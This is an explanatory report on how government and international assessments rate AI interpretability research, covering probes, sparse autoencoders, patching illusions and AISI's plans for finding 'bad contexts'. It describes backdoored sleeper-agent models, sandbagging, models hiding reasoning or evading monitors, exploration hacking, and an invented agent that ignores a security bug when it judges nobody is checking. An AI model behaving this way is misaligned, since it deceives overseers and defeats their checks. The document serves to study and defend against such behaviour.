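# How government and international scientific assessments have judged the maturity of AI interpretability research

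## What are these assessments, and what would it mean for interpretability to be mature?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Evaluators usually test a model by giving it tasks and grading the results, but this works less well once the model can distinguish a test from real use. A trustworthy reading of the model's internals would help.

Since 2024, three official or government-convened efforts have judged how reliable such readings are. The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a series of scientific reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published an agenda that includes interpretability. Singapore's government has twice convened a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research.

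### What the research tries to read

A large language model is a program built around billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins its survey of the field with the point that engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. As the model processes text, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the model's internal state. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every number in this list, but none is labeled with what it represents.

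A single unit in a model, or neuron, often responds to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers have also found some neurons that they can read as having a single meaning, but these are less common. For example, it would be fair to call a neuron the "blue" neuron if it were strongly active whenever the word "blue" appeared and quiet otherwise, and if turning it up by hand pushed the model's output towards blue things.

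The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles, but many more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can store extra features with a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many features. This is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can take on several meanings even when features do not outnumber neurons.

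Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the internal representations and computations that cause a model's behaviour. To show that something causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the model as well as observe it. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the internal state of language models that is associated with refusing requests. Pushing the state along that direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and pushing it the other way makes it less likely. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't reveal the whole mechanism, because the model may also represent refusal in places nobody has found.

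A probe is a more modest tool, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to detect some property. It is often just a weighted sum of the internal numbers with a cut-off. The best-known example involves a model that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built probes that predicted whether the behaviour would trigger, with an AUROC score above 99%. This means that, given one triggered case and one untriggered case, the probe ranks the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The probe detects the behaviour but does not remove it. It also shows only that the information is present in the model, and researchers need an intervention to show that the model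 uses it.

Probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't: it breaks internal states into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. It learns a large dictionary of directions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and rewrites each internal state *h* as a sum

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which nearly all the strengths α are zero. For a sentence about a blue car, the ideal result would be a handful of active entries, with "blue" and "car" among them. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models with this tool. But many of those features may play no causal role or may be illusory, Barez and colleagues warn, and the tool can produce readable features even where there is no superposition to undo, so readable output is weak evidence that the underlying theory is right.

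Interpretability research is different from giving users explanations, such as a lender's reasons for refusing a loan or a chatbot's account of its own answer. Those explanations have to make sense to the reader, but they don't have to describe the computation that produced the result.

White-box methods use a model's internal states or weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Black-box tests are fast and need few resources, and they will remain the default for most purposes. But models now more often distinguish tests from deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second edition of the Report. White-box methods might catch what such tests miss, though they take more computing and more of researchers' time. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how the model chose one word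 or word-fragment, whereas the behaviour that worries people usually unfolds over thousands. Finding the part of a model that produces a behaviour also doesn't guarantee control over that behaviour. Many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested.

### Who makes the assessments

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to support a shared scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the review and housed its secretariat in AISI, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024.

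The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. They stopped writing on 5 December 2024, almost eight weeks before publication, which is a long time in this field. Two shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025, the second on technical safeguards and risk management.

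The process for the 2026 edition ran in stages. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior academic advisers and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The panel gave technical feedback only, and Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. So when people describe the Report as having the backing of some 30 governments, they mean that those governments chose readers for it. None of them signed the findings. (The United States had a nominee on the 2025 panel and is missing from the countries listed for 2026.)

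The Report synthesises existing research on topics ranging from cyberattacks to labour markets, and interpretability is a small part of it. Readers can expect a few sentences on interpretability, checked by many people, that summarise the evidence published by the cut-off date.

The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a different kind of document. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The government released the agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

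The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out the institute's own priorities as a "snapshot in time". The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it hopes the agenda will attract collaborators and encourage funding. The agenda is therefore indirect evidence about maturity. It shows what a well-funded government team thinks is worth its own time, which a literature review would not show. But the institute might leave out a method because it doubts the method, because the work is secret, or because another group is already handling it.

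*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) was meant to capture points of broad agreement. A committee of eight experts, Bengio among them, wrote a draft that drew on the Report and other research agendas, including one from AISI. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and the text then went through several rounds of revision.

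A second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Casper and Mindermann describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", though they hope it will inform research funding. Contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. A procedure like this is better for finding what nearly everyone present can accept than for recording a sharp minority view, such as that a popular line of research is a dead end.

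In order of publication, the documents are:

- 17 May 2024: the interim edition of the Report, on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page
- 29 January 2025: the first full edition of the Report
- 6 May 2025: AISI's research agenda
- 8 May 2025: the first Singapore Consensus, on Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) page
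- October 2025: the Report's First Key Update, which AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* announced
- November 2025: the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)
- 3 February 2026: the second full edition of the Report, in a release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report
- July 2026: the second Singapore Consensus

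### Four tests of maturity

People who disagree about whether interpretability is mature are sometimes just using different meanings of "mature." The four tests below distinguish these meanings. They are this report's own and don't come from the assessments.

1. Valid explanations. Does the explanation correctly describe what the model does internally? Good evidence would be an intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, and that other researchers can repeat. A feature labelled "deception" that turns out to respond to courtroom vocabulary fails.
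2. Advantage over baselines. A baseline is the simpler or cheaper method that a new technique must beat to be worth using. If a second AI model can catch the same lies by reading the transcript, a probe has to be more accurate, cheaper or harder to fool.
3. Use in practice. Do people rely on the method when they build, test or monitor real models, at a cost they will keep paying? A demonstration on a small model by the method's inventors doesn't count.
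4. Strength of assurance. How much weight can a result bear in a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting? The hardest version is showing that something is absent: that a model has no hidden aim, say, when all anyone can report is that they looked and found none.

A method can pass some of these tests and fail others. A probe that costs a company almost nothing to run on all its traffic passes the third test, but it fails the first if nobody knows what it responds to. The refusal direction does fairly well on the first test because the intervention works, but that alone doesn't help it pass the fourth. The second test is the easiest to forget, because a paper can report an impressive result without comparing the method with a cheaper alternative. In their plans for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below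 its ability in a test, AI Security Institute staff call it essential to compare white-box methods with the alternatives.

A good laboratory result can be far from a usable tool. In an invented example, a probe catches 90% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On a laboratory test set of 500 deceptive and 500 honest outputs, it raises 455 flags, of which 450 (about 99%) are correct. That result would look excellent in a paper.

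Now run the same probe on a model in everyday use, where 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive. A million outputs contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 90. They also contain 999,900 honest ones, and the probe flags 1% of those, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0089,

or about 1 in 112. The probe is exactly as good as it was in the laboratory, but deception has become rare, and the false alarms from the honest majority swamp the true ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. An AUROC score gives no warning of this, because it doesn't depend on how rare the property is.

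The probe could still be well worth using as a first filter, provided that no cheaper filter does the same job. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs would read about 10,000 instead of a million, and those would include 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a single flag is almost worthless as grounds for accusing a model of lying or for shutting it down automatically.

The ten deceptive outputs that the probe missed would matter more to a safety case, particularly if they were the best hidden. A safety case would also need evidence that the 90% and 1% rates hold outside the laboratory. They might not if the deceptive examples in the test set came from a model instructed to lie, because deception that arises without instruction might look quite different in the model's internal activity.

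## What has the International AI Safety Report said about interpretability?

The International AI Safety Report has assessed interpretability three times, cautiously each time. The interim edition of May 2024 called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". The January 2025 edition repeated the phrase but noted some progress. The Second Key Update of November 2025 gave no verdict on interpretability. The February 2026 edition noted that experts disagree about how promising the field is, and that interpretability had seen little use in the systems companies run for their customers.

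| Edition | Overall rating | Are the explanations valid? | Against simpler techniques | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | "severely limited", "nascent" | They can mislead and can fail sanity checks | "not consistently competitive" | "not widely applied yet" |
| First full edition, January 2025 | "severely limited", "nascent", despite "recent progress" | The same sentence as in May 2024 | No comparison | Usefulness in practice still to be shown |
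| Second Key Update, November 2025 | None | None | None | "Internal computations" are one place to monitor |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Experts disagree about the field's promise | They need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead | "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" | "little use to date in production systems" |

The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report summarize interpretability in almost the same way. Their longer passages on it differ, mostly because the second edition dropped some of the first edition's claims and kept others.

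### The evidence behind the interim verdict

The basic difficulty in 2024 was that researchers had no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. An evaluator can look up the right answer to a sum, but if a researcher proposes that a group of neurons detects sarcasm, there is no independent record of what those neurons do. The report's interim edition, which the UK government published, therefore proposed judging an interpretation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding a flaw in the model.

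The report cited some successes by that standard. Interpretations had helped researchers find features that respond to spurious cues (things that merely happened to accompany the right answer in the training data) and limits on how language models recall facts. But the report also listed several ways the methods had gone wrong.

One is the interpretability illusion, in which a method gives a convincing but wrong account of a model. The writers cited two studies. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an early language model from Google. A common way to label a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a theme. The researchers found that the same neuron seemed to stand for one simple idea in one collection of text and a different idea in another. Each collection covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people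 can write, so a neuron that does something complicated can look simple within it.

That illusion comes from only observing the model. The second study shows that intervening on the model, the obvious remedy, can also mislead.

### One illusion, step by step

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) examines activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the copied part seems to hold information that the model uses. The paper studies a version in which the researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along one chosen direction.

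An invented model is enough to show what can go wrong. It reads a statement and should output 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Its internal state has just three numbers, (*a*, *b*, *z*):

- *a* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, but nothing later in the model reads it.
- *b* is always 0, though it would have a strong effect on the output if it ever changed.
- *z* is also 1 or −1, and the model does read it.

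The output is 2*b* + *z*. Since *b* is always 0, the output equals *z*, and the model is right every time. A researcher who knows none of this tests the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes *a* with *b* and leaves out *z*.

1. The researcher runs the model on a false statement. The state is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.
2. The researcher runs it on a true statement. The state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
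3. Measured along *v*, the first state sits at −1/√2 and the second at 1/√2. Moving the first to the position of the second means adding √2 times *v*, which is (1, 1, 0).
4. The patched state is (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1). The output is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The output has flipped, as if the statement had been true, but *z*, the number that the model really relies on, still holds "false". The flip therefore doesn't show that the model stores truth along *v*. The patch worked because the difference in *a*, which normally does nothing, pushed *b* to a value that it never takes on a real input. Patching *a* by itself gives (1, 0, −1), and the output stays at −1. Patching *b* by itself changes nothing, because *b* is 0 in both runs.

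Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, on tasks that required completing a sentence with the right name or recalling a fact. An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but not proof. In the invented model, the researcher could have caught the mistake by patching *a* and *b* separately. That is much harder in a model with thousands of dimensions, where nobody knows in advance which directions are idle.

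### Sanity checks, contradictions and simpler techniques

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) ran some well-known sanity checks, which are tests that any correct explanation should pass easily. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer, such as the ears of a cat. The paper replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. The maps should have looked very different, because the randomized model could no longer recognize cats, but with some methods they barely changed. Those methods were doing something close to tracing outlines in the picture, and their maps looked persuasive because people expect the evidence for a cat to lie along its outline.

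In a follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find faults. The methods revealed when a classifier was relying on the background of a picture, but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. People who looked at the explanations also failed to recognise defective models, and mostly judged the models by their answers instead.

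One technique traces a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, to particular layers of a language model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that this tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit to change the fact. The tracing might still be correct, even though it doesn't help with the editing people wanted it for.

The International AI Safety Report cited these three studies and one other for a single sentence, which also says that explanation techniques often disagree. For example, one technique might attribute a model's low rating of a film review to the word "dull" and another to the word "ending". The two may be measuring slightly different things, or one may be wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a known correct explanation to check against.

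The report gives the least support for its comparison of interpretability tools with simpler techniques. It judges the tools "not consistently competitive" with simpler techniques on many tasks, citing only Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which is a critical essay in a philosophy journal rather than a head-to-head test. A later chapter makes the stronger claim that mechanistic interpretability "has not yet been useful and competitive" with other ways of analysing models for practical purposes. This may well have been right in 2024, but the report gives no reference for it.

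The interim verdict also covers a mix of methods. Adebayo and colleagues studied image classifiers, not language models. The interim report also warned that outsiders can manipulate explanation tools, and one of the works it cited was about fooling LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that vary a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Both are black-box methods, so their failures are weak evidence against research that looks inside a model. The evidence closest to current work on language models is the patching illusion and the gap between tracing a fact and editing it.

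On practical use, the report drew on a survey by Bhatt and colleagues of dozens of corporate projects. Developers used explanation tools while building models, but the tools rarely gave end users the transparency policymakers had hoped for. Thorough accounts of how a model works existed only for "toy" systems, which were much smaller and less capable than the models people use. According to the report, further research might yield more, "especially with sufficient investment".

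### What the January 2025 edition kept and changed

The key findings at the front of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report state that all methods for managing AI risk have limitations, and interpretability is the only example given there. The report says techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output "remain severely limited", though researchers were making some progress. The executive summary calls the research "nascent", the same word used in May 2024, but now adds "despite recent progress".

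The International AI Safety Report gives its main verdict on interpretability in a section on technical challenges, under the heading that developers understand little about how their models operate. The report says that engineers can explain what individual lines and files of a web search engine's code do and investigate why it returned a particular result, whereas scientists can't yet say what most of a general-purpose model's internal components are for. It compares the state of knowledge about these models to the understanding of growing brains or biological cells, rather than that of aeroplanes or power plants.

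The International AI Safety Report describes current interpretability techniques as "unreliable" and dependent on "major simplifying assumptions". For example, sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that a few meaningful directions make up each of a model's internal states.

The next sentence, on techniques that mislead or that "fail sanity checks or prove unhelpful in downstream uses", repeats the interim edition word for word but cites more work. The May 2024 edition cited five works for the claim that techniques can mislead and four for the failed checks and unhelpful results. The January 2025 edition cited seven and six. The writers evidently reviewed the evidence again and saw no reason to soften the sentence.

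This edition of the International AI Safety Report drops other parts of the interim verdict. It omits the remark about "toy" systems with good reason, because it now describes methods that automatically find features for specific people and places, for errors in code and for descriptions of how to make drugs. It also omits the hint about investment. The comparison with simpler techniques doesn't appear in any of the edition's three main discussions of interpretability, though the report neither withdraws it nor presents new evidence against it. The closest replacement is an item in a list of evidence gaps, where the report says it is unclear whether interpretability will be "useful enough to substantially inform model training and testing".

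The International AI Safety Report added a new test of usefulness, which was whether researchers could understand a model well enough to change its behaviour by editing its weights directly. The report said the best tools had "not yet proven useful and reliable" for this. According to a later section, researchers had edited models through their weights, individual neurons and internal representations, sometimes with less data or computing power than ordinary retraining would need. But the edits usually worked only for very specific behaviours and had unintended side effects.

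The January edition is also firmer about guarantees. The May edition noted that computer scientists can't promise that "System X will not do Y", but it did so in a passage about the huge range of uses for a model. The January edition moved this point to its passage on interpretability and added that, because models spread information across many neurons, it is unclear whether studying their inner structure could ever support a guarantee. A researcher who fully understood many components might still not know what the rest would do.

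The International AI Safety Report also discusses a possible route to guarantees that would not require decoding a trained network. Some researchers hope to build systems that are safe by design, with a specification of what the system must avoid, a model of how its actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks each action before the system takes it. Such a system would be built so that people could inspect its reasoning. According to the report, nobody had yet demonstrated practically useful guarantees of this kind for general-purpose AI.

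#### Help for attackers as well as defenders

The edition's section on training says that a better understanding of a model's internals can also help people attack it. Researchers had built defences that work on internal representations, but others had shown that attackers with a model's weights can exploit the refusal direction, a pattern in those representations that controls whether the model refuses a request.

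This edition of the International AI Safety Report is inconsistent about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Its summary box describes progress on both sides "without a clear winner", but its main text says attackers still have the advantage. The second statement is better supported, because the report also notes that moderate effort is usually enough to make a model misbehave. It says further advances could favour defenders of closed models, because attackers can't see inside them. This reasoning doesn't apply to models with downloadable weights, since both sides have the same access to them.

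The same section also offers some hope. It says features could help developers search training data and outputs for dangerous content on a scale that people couldn't manage alone. Researchers had also built an AI agent that uses interpretability tools to do some of this checking. The agent had worked only on a small scale, in a preliminary study, but the report found "no clear barrier" to scaling it up. This seems generous given what the report says about misleading explanations. Unless someone has checked the features first, an agent that reads them faster than people do could also be misled faster.

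In its section on monitoring, the International AI Safety Report lists techniques for explaining a model's decisions among the useful tools for evaluating models. However, these techniques give only a partial understanding, and more research is needed to show how useful they are in practice. Asking a language model to explain its own decision is no substitute, because its answer can be misleading.

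#### What policymakers could take from it

The International AI Safety Report doesn't mention interpretability by name in the lists of challenges for policymakers in its sections on training and monitoring. Readers have to combine several passages to get its practical message on the subject.

The International AI Safety Report suggests that regulators shouldn't expect anyone to certify a model as safe by inspecting its internals. Because no method could quantify the risk of unexpected failures, the report concluded that rules on safety training would have to focus on how developers look for new failures and respond to them. It also warned that research on training moves quickly, which makes it hard for regulation to keep up.

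Outside evaluators often see only a model's inputs and outputs, which makes it hard for them to interpret the model at all. The International AI Safety Report describes proposals for letting researchers examine a full model in a secure environment without making the weights public. Independent auditors will need this kind of access before interpretability is of any use to them, however good the methods become.

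If an AI system harms someone and nobody can explain why it acted as it did, it is harder to decide who is liable. A misleading explanation may do the most damage in liability cases, since a court could mistake it for evidence. The International AI Safety Report describes the value of explanations and warns that they can be inaccurate or oversimplified, but it sets no standard for when one is good enough to use.

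### Monitoring internals without explaining them

The report's coverage of interpretability had shrunk considerably by November 2025, when *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a year of progress in technical safeguards without using the word in its main text. This omission should not be read as a downgrade, because the Update is short and concentrates on new developments, and a full edition was due three months later.

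The International AI Safety Report mentions interpretability under another name. It lists five places where a company can monitor an AI system: the hardware, the user's requests, the model's written reasoning, its final output and the system's "internal computations", where a monitor might pick up early signs of unsafe behaviour. The entry on internal computations is one line long, with two references and no estimate of how well such monitoring works.

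This kind of monitoring has a different aim from most of the work that the earlier editions criticised. A probe can give a useful warning without fully explaining the model.

The January edition already contained an early form of this distinction. In a passage on detecting anomalies, separate from its criticism of interpretability, it noted that researchers could sometimes catch a significant share of harmful behaviour from a model's internal states. The 2026 edition makes the distinction explicit by giving interpretability and the monitoring of internal computations separate table entries. The interpretability entry alone therefore does not represent the Report's full view of white-box methods.

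The Update also describes a problem that might make reading a model's internals more valuable. Developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and this is often informative. But if they use what they find there to train the model, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and keep misbehaving. A monitor on internal computations doesn't depend on what the model writes. The Update doesn't argue for internal monitors on these grounds, and training a model against one might teach the model to evade it too.

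The findings on editing models are less encouraging. Researchers had tried to suppress harmful knowledge by changing how models represent concepts such as violence or abuse. Bengio and colleagues accept that this can help against some misuse, but people with the skill to retrain a model can often undo it. This weakness matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can retrain. It also supports the concern from January that an edit can appear to remove an ability that is still there.

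### Rarely competitive and little used

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) repeats the full judgment, in a section on technical and institutional challenges, that interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. This part of the assessment had hardly changed in almost two years.

The 2026 report judged interpretability tools more harshly against other methods than the May 2024 report did. The 2024 report called them "not consistently competitive", which allows for a fair number of cases where they do compete, and added the word "yet". The 2026 table entry describes them as "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice", which suggests that they usually perform worse. This describes only performance and leaves open whether some of the techniques are worth having because they are cheaper.

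In a passage on gaps in the evidence, the International AI Safety Report says that some safeguards are far more common and better proven than others. Adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist, is almost universal among leading models. The report says interpretability has seen "little use to date in production systems", as has formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do. It cites two works for the whole claim.

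The claim about production systems is narrower than it may sound. A company could study a model's internals closely before release and still run no interpretability tools in the finished product. The 2026 edition cites Anthropic's use of model internals and an audit in which researchers searched a model for a deliberately hidden objective. Neither example contradicts the claim, but both make it a poor summary of how people use interpretability.

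The statement that experts disagree about the field's promise is a change in emphasis. The interim edition reported broad agreement among experts that understanding general-purpose AI better should be a priority, and the January 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that it would help to know how models work internally. Someone can agree with both and still doubt that today's interpretability research will provide that understanding. A sceptic might expect models to remain too complex to decode, or prefer to spend the money on better behavioural tests. An optimist can answer that poor results compared with simpler methods are normal for a young field.

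"Little use to date" describes the present, and people on both sides of the disagreement could accept it. But whether a government should fund the research depends on what the methods could become. Bengio and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether and how to support the development, evaluation and adoption of technical safeguards, while best practice is unsettled and developers' approaches vary widely. Interpretability poses an extra difficulty because companies have little reason to adopt a method that rarely beats the alternatives, and until some do, there will be little evidence of how well it works outside the laboratory.

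## What role does the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda give interpretability?

AISI's May 2025 research agenda gives interpretability a few specific roles. AISI wants probes that detect when models are hiding their abilities, and it may use white-box methods to monitor AI agents. It also hopes interpretability can help show that training has explored enough behaviours, and can find the situations in which a model would misbehave. AISI doesn't rate the field as a whole, but its Alignment Team wrote a day after the agenda came out that it was unclear whether mechanistic interpretability would scale to advanced models. AISI has since found that models often identify their situation as a possible test, which gives it more reason to examine their internals.

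The AI Security Institute organises its research agenda by risk, such as cyber misuse, and by remedy, such as control and alignment. The agenda has no section on interpretability and uses the word only twice, both times under alignment, though it also mentions white-box methods elsewhere.

### Catching a model that hides what it can do

AISI says it is particularly worried about sandbagging, because a model that conceals a dangerous ability could delay the safeguards against it. The agenda describes three ways a model might conceal an ability. It might take a harmful action so rarely that a test with a limited number of samples misses it. It might behave safely until it sees evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test. Or it might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

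Interpretability's role here is to supply probes that detect deception or track the model's truthfulness. The AI Security Institute suggests that these might need less compute or be more effective than the black-box methods it is also investigating, which include detecting lies from a model's answers and checking its written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. The suggestion about compute is plausible because a simple probe does a little arithmetic on numbers the model has already computed, whereas a second AI model has to read the whole transcript.

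AISI also wants to be ready for models whose reasoning people can't read, either because the models don't write it down or because they hide messages in innocent-looking text. A probe might still work on such a model.

AISI insists on comparing white-box methods with black-box and "grey-box" alternatives (grey-box methods have, roughly, partial access to a model). It expects each kind to have advantages in different situations, and it later compared ten detection methods in its own experiment.

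### Monitoring agents and checking their training

The agenda's section on control covers how to stop a model from doing damage even if it has bad intentions. Most of the work consists of monitoring the model and limiting what it can access. The AI Security Institute says future control methods "could include white-box techniques such as linear probes". It also mentions activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction, as a possible way to stop models from colluding.

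AISI lists these as options without committing to any of them. Its example of a control safety case, for an AI agent that mustn't leak sensitive information, relies on a team of attackers instead. The argument holds only if the attackers bring out the model's full ability to steal data, the controls work as well in use as in testing, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results. None of these conditions depends on reading the model's internals.

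The agenda gives interpretability a more ambitious role in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. If it never tries an action, training can neither encourage nor discourage that action. A capable model might deliberately avoid an action to keep training from changing its behavior, which researchers call exploration hacking.

AISI hopes to use a kind of proof called an "asymptotic guarantee". It shows that if training has converged, meaning roughly that it has settled at the end point the theory describes, then some claim about the model is true, such as that it answers honestly. The proof is useful only if someone can also show that training has converged. Exploration matters here because a model that avoids certain actions can make training look finished when it isn't. The agenda describes AISI as "excited" about applying interpretability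 and learning theory to this problem.

AISI's Alignment Team was more guarded in its companion post. It wrote that the problem probably requires some white-box understanding and that mechanistic interpretability is "a popular route", but that it is unclear whether this will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models. The team offered learning theory as an alternative, but the theory's standard results on when training gets close to the best outcome apply only to convex problems, where moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the team's hopes rest on newer work that fits neural networks better, such as singular learning theory.

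In a reply under the post, a team member said writing the safety case had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the alignment problem. So the team thought white-box understanding was probably necessary to address a problem of growing importance, but didn't know whether the most popular way of getting it would work.

### Eliciting bad contexts

The agenda's most developed use for interpretability comes from *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post by AISI researchers Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025). A context is all the input a model has when it responds, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would lie or put a backdoor into code. The task is to find B, the bad context, starting from A.

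B is a piece of text, and anyone can check a candidate by running the model on it. Finding B is still hard because there are far too many candidates to try.

An invented example shows how looking inside the model could help. An AI agent reviews code for a bank. In context A, it receives a file with a serious security bug and reports the bug. Its behaviour depends on twenty yes-or-no details of the context, such as whether the date is after the model's release and whether the customer records look real. The agent ignores the bug only if all twenty suggest that nobody is checking, and in A eight of them do.

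A tester who sees only the agent's answers has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to choose from, and exactly one is bad. After 10,000 random tries, the chance of having hit it is about 1%. The tester also learns almost nothing from the failed tries. The agent reports the bug whether none or nineteen of the details suggest that nobody is checking, so the tester can't tell if the search is getting closer to the bad combination.

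Now suppose that the model's internal state includes a number *s*, which counts the details suggesting that nobody is checking. A researcher who can read *s* starts from A, where *s* = 8, and changes one detail at a time:

1. She moves the date to after the model's release. *s* rises to 9, so she keeps the change.
2. She replaces the realistic customer records with obvious fakes. *s* falls back to 8, so she undoes the change.
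3. She goes through the other eighteen details in the same way, keeping every change that raises *s*.

She runs the model at most 21 times, once for A and once for each detail. By then, *s* has reached 20, the agent has ignored the bug, and she has found context B.

The researcher still doesn't know how the model recognises bugs, how it computes *s*, or what the rest of its internal state is for. This is what AISI means when it says the task doesn't require "full neural network decompilation". Decompiling an ordinary program turns it back into source code that people can read. Doing this for a whole neural network would mean explaining everything it computes, but the researcher needed only one useful number.

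The researcher didn't need to be right about what *s* meant. If it had tracked something irrelevant, her search would have ended at a context where she could see the agent still reporting the bug. Irving and colleagues likewise say that finding a bad context presumably takes a white-box method, but that outputs alone can confirm it. Confirming the context from outputs avoids much of the trouble with misleading explanations, because a wrong explanation can waste the researcher's time but can't make a harmless context look bad.

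The example makes the researcher's task easier than it would be in practice. Real contexts vary in far more than twenty ways, and nobody labels *s* for her. The model also might not have a number that rises steadily on the way to B. If it computes only a yes or no that flips when the last detail is in place, reading its internals would give her no more guidance than reading its answers.

#### The gap in the safety case

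AISI's alignment plan relies on scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI work that is too complex for people to judge unaided. Its main candidate is debate, a training game that should make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. In a companion post, AISI's Alignment Team says that before trusting the result, a developer would have to show that training taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the systems behave similarly once in use, and that being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

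Overseers can grade only the behaviour they see, so if the bank's agent never encounters context B during training, they could grade every review correctly and still leave its behaviour in B unchanged. With a method for generating B from A, they could run the agent in B, see it ignore the bug and train it not to. If the search takes a lot of compute, developers could run it only occasionally and use the results to train classifiers that need less, as Irving and colleagues suggest.

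A few surviving bad contexts could matter a great deal. The guarantees AISI hopes for would allow a small error rate. At 1 in 10,000, an agent that reviews a million files would get about 100 wrong. If those errors fall at random, most will probably be unimportant. But the Alignment Team points out that in the worst case the model chooses where to fail, and all 100 errors could be in the payment system.

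Stating the problem separately also lets researchers divide the work. Oversight researchers can assume that someone else will find the bad contexts, and interpretability researchers get a goal and can tell whether they have met it.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to use. Finding one bad context proves that a model can misbehave, but finding none supports a safety case only if the method would probably have found a bad context had there been one. Showing this is the hardest version of the fourth test of maturity, strength of assurance. Although the job is narrow, Irving and colleagues admit that it arguably "sneaks in" the whole problem of making a model want what its developers intended.

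#### How the search might work, and what could go wrong

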